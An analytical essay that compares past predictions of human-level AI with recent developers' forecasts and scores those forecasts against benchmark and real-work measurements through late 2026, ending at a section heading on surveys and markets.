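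Many early AI researchers believed that a machine able to play chess brilliantly would have the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited the victory to chess knowledge as well as speed, but admitted that computers were "still far behind people" in complex everyday environments. A machine can therefore pass its builders' test without having the ability the test was meant to detect.

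Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It failed on either date, because machines still can't do many physical jobs. Muehlhauser thinks the context softens the claim, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to the secretary and spend her time operating. Simon could likewise have expected people to keep some jobs that machines were able to do, so he may have meant the forecast literally.

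Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was wrong too, by any usual definition of a generation. A more extreme prediction often attributed to him is probably not his. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

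Some predicted dates moved later as they approached. In 1962, Good guessed 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his guess back 16 years, to around 1994, give or take ten years.

### The Lighthill report and the Fifth Generation

By the early 1970s, funders had noticed that AI research was falling short of its aims. Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess it, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that most researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years. Lighthill mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider 100 sequences of two steps but 10 billion sequences of ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones.

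Lighthill also quoted letters from scientists who still thought in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt them, but several of his own forecasts also failed. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s the US Postal Service had machines reading handwritten addresses. He also doubted that translation programs would become versatile enough to be commercially valuable. He had judged the methods of 1972 correctly but was wrong to assume that later ones would share their limits.

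Lighthill's independence is also open to question. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that the council worried about the cost of new computers and indicated fairly strongly what it expected him to find. British money for basic AI research dried up soon afterwards, which made slow progress more likely.

Japan's government tried next, with a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programs written as statements of logic. It spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

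The engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project reached their target speed of 100 million logical inferences per second, according to one outside expert's *Evaluation Report*. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who had followed the project from the start, agreed that they had met their technical goals. But Shapiro (1992) had also hoped that they would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt and have commercial uses well on the way. Neither happened. By then the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government offered the software free to anyone. A New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* quotes the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, on critics who complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

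The project's planners had money, patience and a numerical target, but the target measured progress on an approach that didn't achieve their goal. Anyone who treats rising scores as progress toward AGI risks making the same mistake.

### Counting the predictions

Famous quotations could be unrepresentative, so *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave even odds, and sorted the predictors into 62 experts and 33 others.

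The experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years from when they were writing, as did 39 percent of the non-experts (13 of 33). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and these had a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

Most predictors did not choose dates near the end of their own lives, when AI could still save them from death, though researchers had expected that they might. Among 55 predictors whose life expectancy the researchers could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of it.

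One explanation for the poor record of AGI predictions is that forecasters get little practice or feedback. Experts judge well when they make similar judgments repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting AGI makes the judgment once and may wait decades to learn whether it was right.

The finding is weaker than it looks, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the first AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews. The failed predictions used for comparison also necessarily exclude many long-range forecasts, since one made in 1970 for 2030 could not have failed by 2012. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cautions that comparing failed predictions with all predictions isn't the same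 as comparing old ones with new ones.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who made public statements predicted earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys, and that AGI researchers were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Developers who announce dates for AGI belong to both of the more optimistic groups, which is a reason to add some years to their dates.

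### Late and never

A missed date shows that the forecaster was wrong about timing, but it is much weaker evidence that the goal is impossible. Someone who took the passing of Simon's ten-year deadline in 1967 as proof that computers would never beat the world chess champion would have been more wrong than Simon. Machines now use language and solve many problems once reserved for humans, which were two of the four aims in the Dartmouth proposal. This took more than half a century, though the proposers expected to make headway in a summer.

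Pessimistic predictions may also have been wrong. Organizers of a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 percent chose "never". It is too early to score those answers, but many of the participants would probably answer differently today.

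The aims also outlasted the methods. Neither Simon's programs nor Japan's logic machines led directly to today's language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. The Dartmouth proposal listed neural networks third among its seven topics. If language models stall, developers could likewise lose years, though the aim might still be possible. But supporters of an impossible aim would also say that it was merely late, so anyone who says this needs some evidence that the aim can be achieved.

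### Aims in other fields

People who think experts underestimate new technology often cite nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way to get power from atoms. If a neutron struck an atom and released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep growing.

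Rutherford, like Lighthill, was right about the methods he knew. Szilard didn't know which element would work and spent years testing the wrong ones. Physicists could track their progress with a single number only after chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. That number, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and a reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team measured about 0.87 in an early design in 1941 and passed 1 in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Szilard's aim took nine years to achieve, and for the first five an observer could hardly have told it from a hopeless one.

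Apollo began from a much stronger position. When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, the United States had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. But engineers knew the physics, had working rockets and could test each stage of the journey separately. NASA landed two men in July 1969.

The Human Genome Project mostly involved doing a known task on a very large scale. When it started in 1990, biologists could already read short stretches of DNA and knew they had about 3 billion letters to read. They planned to take 15 years and announced that they had finished after 13. They had left out about 8 percent of the genome, which other scientists completed in 2022, so even this success depended partly on what counted as finished.

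The basic physics of fusion was also known, since fusion powers the Sun. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05. However, the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion power station exists yet. Fusion's supporters blame a lack of money as well as the physics, and they are partly right. In 1976 American planners set out schedules that depended on funding, and Congress later provided far less than the faster ones required.

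Driverless cars show how long the last stage of development can take. In 2004 the best entrant in a US military race across the Mojave Desert managed about 7 miles, and a year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. A car that handles ordinary streets can still fail in rare situations, which take a long time to find. As late as 2022, Russell suggested that self-driving projects might fail, and that this might help turn researchers away from relying on deep learning.

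Theranos raised hundreds of millions of dollars by claiming that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its machines could do only a few of them, and it ran most of its tests on other companies' equipment. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Her crime was lying about what the machines could already do, not failing to achieve the aim. She was able to mislead people for years because outsiders had so little chance to test the machines.

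| Aim | Known science at the outset | Working prototype | Measurable progress | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1933 | In part | No | From 1939 | Few, because of wartime secrecy | Achieved in 1942 |
| Apollo, 1961 | Yes | Rockets and one short crewed flight | Yes | Public flights | Achieved on time |
| Human genome, 1990 | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Yes | Public data | Mostly achieved, two years early |
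| Fusion power, 1955 | Yes | Only a bomb | Yes | Published experiments | Not yet achieved |
| Driverless cars, 2004 | Yes | Yes, but unreliable | Yes | Races, later regulators | Achieved late, in some places |
| Theranos, 2003 | For some tests | No | Kept secret | Very few | Collapsed |

Known science and measurable progress evidently help developers reach a declared aim, but fusion had both and is still decades late. Secrecy alone doesn't distinguish fraud from success, because Fermi's team worked in secret too. Unlike the frauds, though, his team had physicists with no stake in a business checking one another's measurements.

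### Choosing a reference class

A natural way to use such cases is to find the group that AGI belongs to, its reference class, and see how often members of the group succeeded. For small groups, a simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 100 percent. If s of n attempts succeeded, the estimated chance for the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The fifteen expired predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected all failed, which would give the next dated prediction of human-level AI a 1/17 chance of coming true, or about 6 percent. If AGI is instead grouped with huge scientific projects such as the nuclear chain reaction, Apollo and the Human Genome Project, all three of which succeeded, its chance is 4/5, or 80 percent. Adding fusion, which has not succeeded, lowers that to 67 percent. The arithmetic is the same each time, so the estimate depends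 almost entirely on the choice of group.

Both extremes are also biased. The 6 percent is the estimated chance that a prediction will come true by its date, which is a stricter test than whether AGI will ever arrive. It also comes from a record that was bound to look bad, because every attempt at something new fails until the first success. For example, no one had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by November 1942, and the first succeeded the next month.

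The 80 percent figure depends on a group that contains only projects people remember. Apollo is remembered for its ambition and Theranos for fraud, but hardly anyone remembers the American effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. The engineers were honest and the idea was physically possible, but they couldn't make a useful aircraft. A fair sample of declared aims would include many projects like it, but nobody has assembled such a sample.

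The common story that AI experts have always expected success within twenty years is unfair to many of them, and it persists because people remember the boldest predictions. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns might require a different type of computer. He later wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. According to Muehlhauser's figures for a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent of those who answered expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 percent thought they would take more than 50, which meant after 2022.

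### What today's effort has in common with these cases

Modern AI is easier to check than Theranos was. More than a billion people use the products and can see what they do, so a company couldn't hide for long that its models didn't work. As with Theranos, though, there are things outsiders can't test, such as unreleased models and claims about what the next ones will do.

Current models, like the driverless cars of 2005, are working prototypes of part of the aim. They do some tasks better than experts and fail at others unexpectedly, and the rest of the work could again take much longer than the first demonstrations suggest. Developers of AGI have far more money than fusion researchers ever had, but they have no measure like k, with a known threshold for success. They have many benchmarks, but a machine can reach a benchmark without the general ability it was meant to show, as Deep Blue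 did.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" (hard work and money) and "insight" (new ideas) is more useful than any single comparison. People predict grind fairly well. Apollo and the genome project were mostly grind, whereas Szilard needed a discovery he could not have scheduled. Developers who rely on scaling laws are in effect claiming that AGI has become a matter of grind. If they are right, Apollo is a fair comparison. If they still need an idea as important as fission, their predicted dates deserve little more trust than Good's.

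Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an insight that nobody could schedule. Developers hope to get some of their insights by using computing power to run models that work on AI research. But nobody can yet list the ideas that AGI still requires, or say whether there are any. Mathematicians, by contrast, can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly and check a proof of it, and the Human Genome Project's planners knew how many letters of DNA they had to read.

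## Developers' dated forecasts against measured progress

The heads of today's AI companies set much shorter deadlines than Good or Simon did, so anyone can already score several of their forecasts. A fair assessment uses the original wording, because headlines tend to drop words like "may" and "probably". It also covers doubters' forecasts that AI wouldn't do something by a given date.

A forecast is right if the event it predicted, in the ordinary meaning of its words, happened by the deadline, and too early if the event happened later. A forecast that something "may" happen can't be wrong, but we can still check whether the event happened.

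| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "vastly smarter than humans" (Musk) | July 2020 | July 2025 | Wrong |
| AI smarter than any single human (Musk) | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| First agents "join the workforce" (Altman) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right, but only a "may" |
| AI writes 90 percent of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Too early |
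| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Still open |
| AI that finds "novel insights" (Altman) | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Right |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

### The builders' record

Musk has the worst record. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and a month later he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that it would probably happen "within two years". The last of these deadlines passed in April 2026, when the best AI agents still failed at most of the freelance projects that ordinary professionals complete. Forecasts hedged with "probably" will sometimes be wrong, but most of them should come true. Musk had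 already moved the date in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum that AI might surpass any human by the end of that year and would do so by 2027 at the latest.

Altman made a more careful forecast in *Reflections*, a post from January 2025, where he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did start work in programming, where programmers began handing whole tasks to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It is much less clear whether they changed what companies produced. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, though they felt faster (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Those tools are now long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a company's impression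 that AI has made it more productive.

Critics quote Amodei's forecast about code most often. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in "three to six months", and that in a year it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant. In October, Google reported that AI generated nearly half of its code, so the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Amodei replied the same month that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who looked into the claim, thought it was probably true of some teams at Anthropic but not of the whole company. A year later Anthropic told investors that its models wrote "a large and growing share" of its code, so Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code, but it took longer than he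 predicted.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Suppose a programmer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to people. If AI takes over 90 percent of the writing and nothing else, 73 percent of the work remains, so the programmer finishes the same job only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.73). Amodei acknowledged in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

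Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI had already produced a computer-checked proof of another Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. Altman didn't predict that particular proof, but he correctly forecast the year in which AI would start to produce results of this kind.

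Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters most because it comes closest to the aim of matching or surpassing human intelligence. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". It described systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. These systems would be able to use any interface a person uses for digital work, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections.

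The deadline for Anthropic's forecast is still a few months away. The proofs suggest that AI has reached this level in mathematics, but "most disciplines" is a much wider claim. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who tried Anthropic's newest model before its release, applied an easier test, whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he answered "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A model that doesn't quite match most experts doesn't match Nobel winners across most fields either. Anthropic might release something better by March, but it named no test or judge, so people will probably disagree about the result, as they did about the AGI clause. Amodei had also moved the date a little by January 2026, when he wrote that world-transforming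 AI could be two years away.

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

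That definition sets no required success rate. On 18 November OpenAI published more measurements, again under the title *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, its agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. A human intern who finished fewer than half of their half-day tasks alone might still be useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for supervision. But the company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, which makes this weaker evidence than a forecast that outsiders could score.

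By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can score those forecasts until around 2030. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how well calibrated its forecasters are. A handful of famous quotations from developers doesn't fill that gap, but the quotations do suggest that developers forecast particular abilities better than general ones, and that they mostly err by expecting too much too soon.

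### The doubters' record

Professional forecasters, by contrast, have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The tournament's experts gave an 8.6 percent chance. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold.

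The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better:

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One bad score could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 tries. But the tournament also asked about three other AI benchmarks, and across all four the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened. The experts gave 24.6 percent, which is better but still poor.

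These results count against the assumption that careful, disinterested forecasters are right and enthusiasts are exaggerating. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because the Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who read it without checking the date could take it for a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that didn't arrive.

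Williams agrees that the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Some caution is warranted because Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Many people have also published stories about the future of AI, and people remember the ones that came true. But the scenario was detailed enough that it could have been wrong in many places, and when Kokotajlo got the timing of an event wrong, he often expected it later than it happened.

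### How long a task AI can finish

METR produces the best-known measure of AI progress. Its staff collect tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically, and pay skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a curve fitted to the results predicts the agent's chance of success at each length. In simple form, the curve is:

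P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If k is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

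Even people who follow these figures closely have trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure is close to the original guess, but the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

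The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares them with people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

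The second analysis raises a bigger problem for extending the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal amounts of progress, and nobody knows how hard the next steps will be.

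Small differences in the trend also change forecasts a great deal over a few years. Going from 27 hours to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 6.2 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a one-year horizon in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2030. Either result would be extraordinary, but even a one-year horizon wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, because METR's tasks come from only a few kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which the chart doesn't measure.

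### Work that a computer can't mark

Developers can train models intensively on tasks with checkable answers, because a program can check millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Most jobs don't have answers a program can check, so a better test of the stated aim is whether AI can do work that a person has to judge.

The Remote Labor Index does this with real freelance projects, such as designing a building, animating a video or analyzing data. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a human professional delivered to the client, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. So Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 was far too early for most freelance work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing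 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Few measures are as close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, because people paid for these freelance projects. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is hard to explain as hype. But an agent that fails at nearly six projects in ten is far from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a clear end, while many jobs consist largely of working out what needs to be done.

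Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

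The detailed grades look better than the pass rate of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the standard on average, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so their gap at real work suggests that the benchmarks leave out something employers care about.

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

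Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, tested experimental judgment and got a very different result. It gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They decided which experiments to run and what the results meant. The same coding agent did the programming for all of them, so a model couldn't win by writing better code. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

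The results are compatible if choosing experiments is easier than choosing questions. In *TasteVal*, someone had already chosen the question, and the outcome showed who had searched well. Someone designing a new test of AI has to notice what existing tests miss, and only an expert can judge whether they succeeded. AI may therefore get very good at searching for answers while people continue to choose the questions, which could still make AI research much faster.

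### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's business plan depends on AI doing the research that produces better AI, so the most relevant thing to measure is whether AI has started doing that research. METR spent months inside the company examining data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It published its conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

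METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The public evidence is a comparison of how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could still argue that there was one unusually large jump and no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

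Gaining index points twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean approaching AGI twice as fast. Nobody knows how many points separate today's models from AGI or whether later points are harder to gain, and Epoch's test shows that models with the same score can perform differently on real work. The estimate of how much AI contributed is a judgment. More computing power and a few good human ideas can also speed up progress.

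Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive in a race that Anthropic itself calls dangerous, but it means the public has to rely on METR's assessment. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

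Even so, METR's assessment is stronger evidence than a statement by Anthropic. METR doesn't sell AI, and according to Mowshowitz its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so prior belief can't easily explain its conclusion. Some of the doubt about what insiders know is therefore now about how to interpret their evidence rather than whether they are telling the truth.

### The forecasts for 2027

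The assessment immediately affected the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its writers considered that the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In early 2026, the group found that progress on the measures it could check had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. By then Kokotajlo didn't expect AI to automate coding until late 2029. He moved that forecast up to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

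The dates moved much further on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

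They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent. They then estimated new dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research judgment gave the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

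The February 2027 estimate is the least convincing of these. If a model gave an event less than a 4 percent chance and the event happened, the model is probably wrong, and keeping only the few simulations in which it happened doesn't fix the model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but couldn't settle on an explanation. The other estimates agree more closely, but several rest on data from one company, so they could share the same error. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had already admitted in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any would.

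Mowshowitz (2026), who usually expects rapid progress, was more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts behind these forecasts are badly misleading. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on the companies' own work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggested that by September 2026 the best models would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks lasting 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the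 forecasts implied.

The comparison is a little unfair to METR because its 27 hours in November was for a 50 percent success rate. If k is still about 1, the comparable figure at 80 percent is about 7 hours. That is still about 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam is right that performance on clean tasks greatly overstates what AI can reliably do in a real company.

AI could still be speeding up research. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone, and an assistant that fails half the time can save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. The agents are also much better at checking training runs than at writing inference code, so the kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's assessment concerns Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Naam responds to that objection, but Anthropic has kept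 private most of the data that could test it, and he calls on the company to publish as much as OpenAI does.

Williams, who is sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will advance, and largely don't dispute its direction. The measurements support that view. Skeptics can cite Epoch's staff standard or OpenAI's 12 minutes as evidence that AGI isn't here, but both sets of tests are recent, and low scores can rise quickly, as the Remote Labor Index shows.

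The AI Futures forecast has a deadline of December 2027, but it may be difficult to score. Under its definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. No company has to make that choice or disclose its preference. The clearest public sign would be that a company's models kept improving at the same pace after its researchers had stopped directing the work.

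## What independent researchers and financial markets expect

AI company leaders gain when others expect great things of AI. Academic researchers gain much less, and bond investors lose money whether they expect too much or too little. If researchers and investors expected roughly what the developers do, the developers' forecasts and warnings would be harder to explain as salesmanship.

### The Grace surveys

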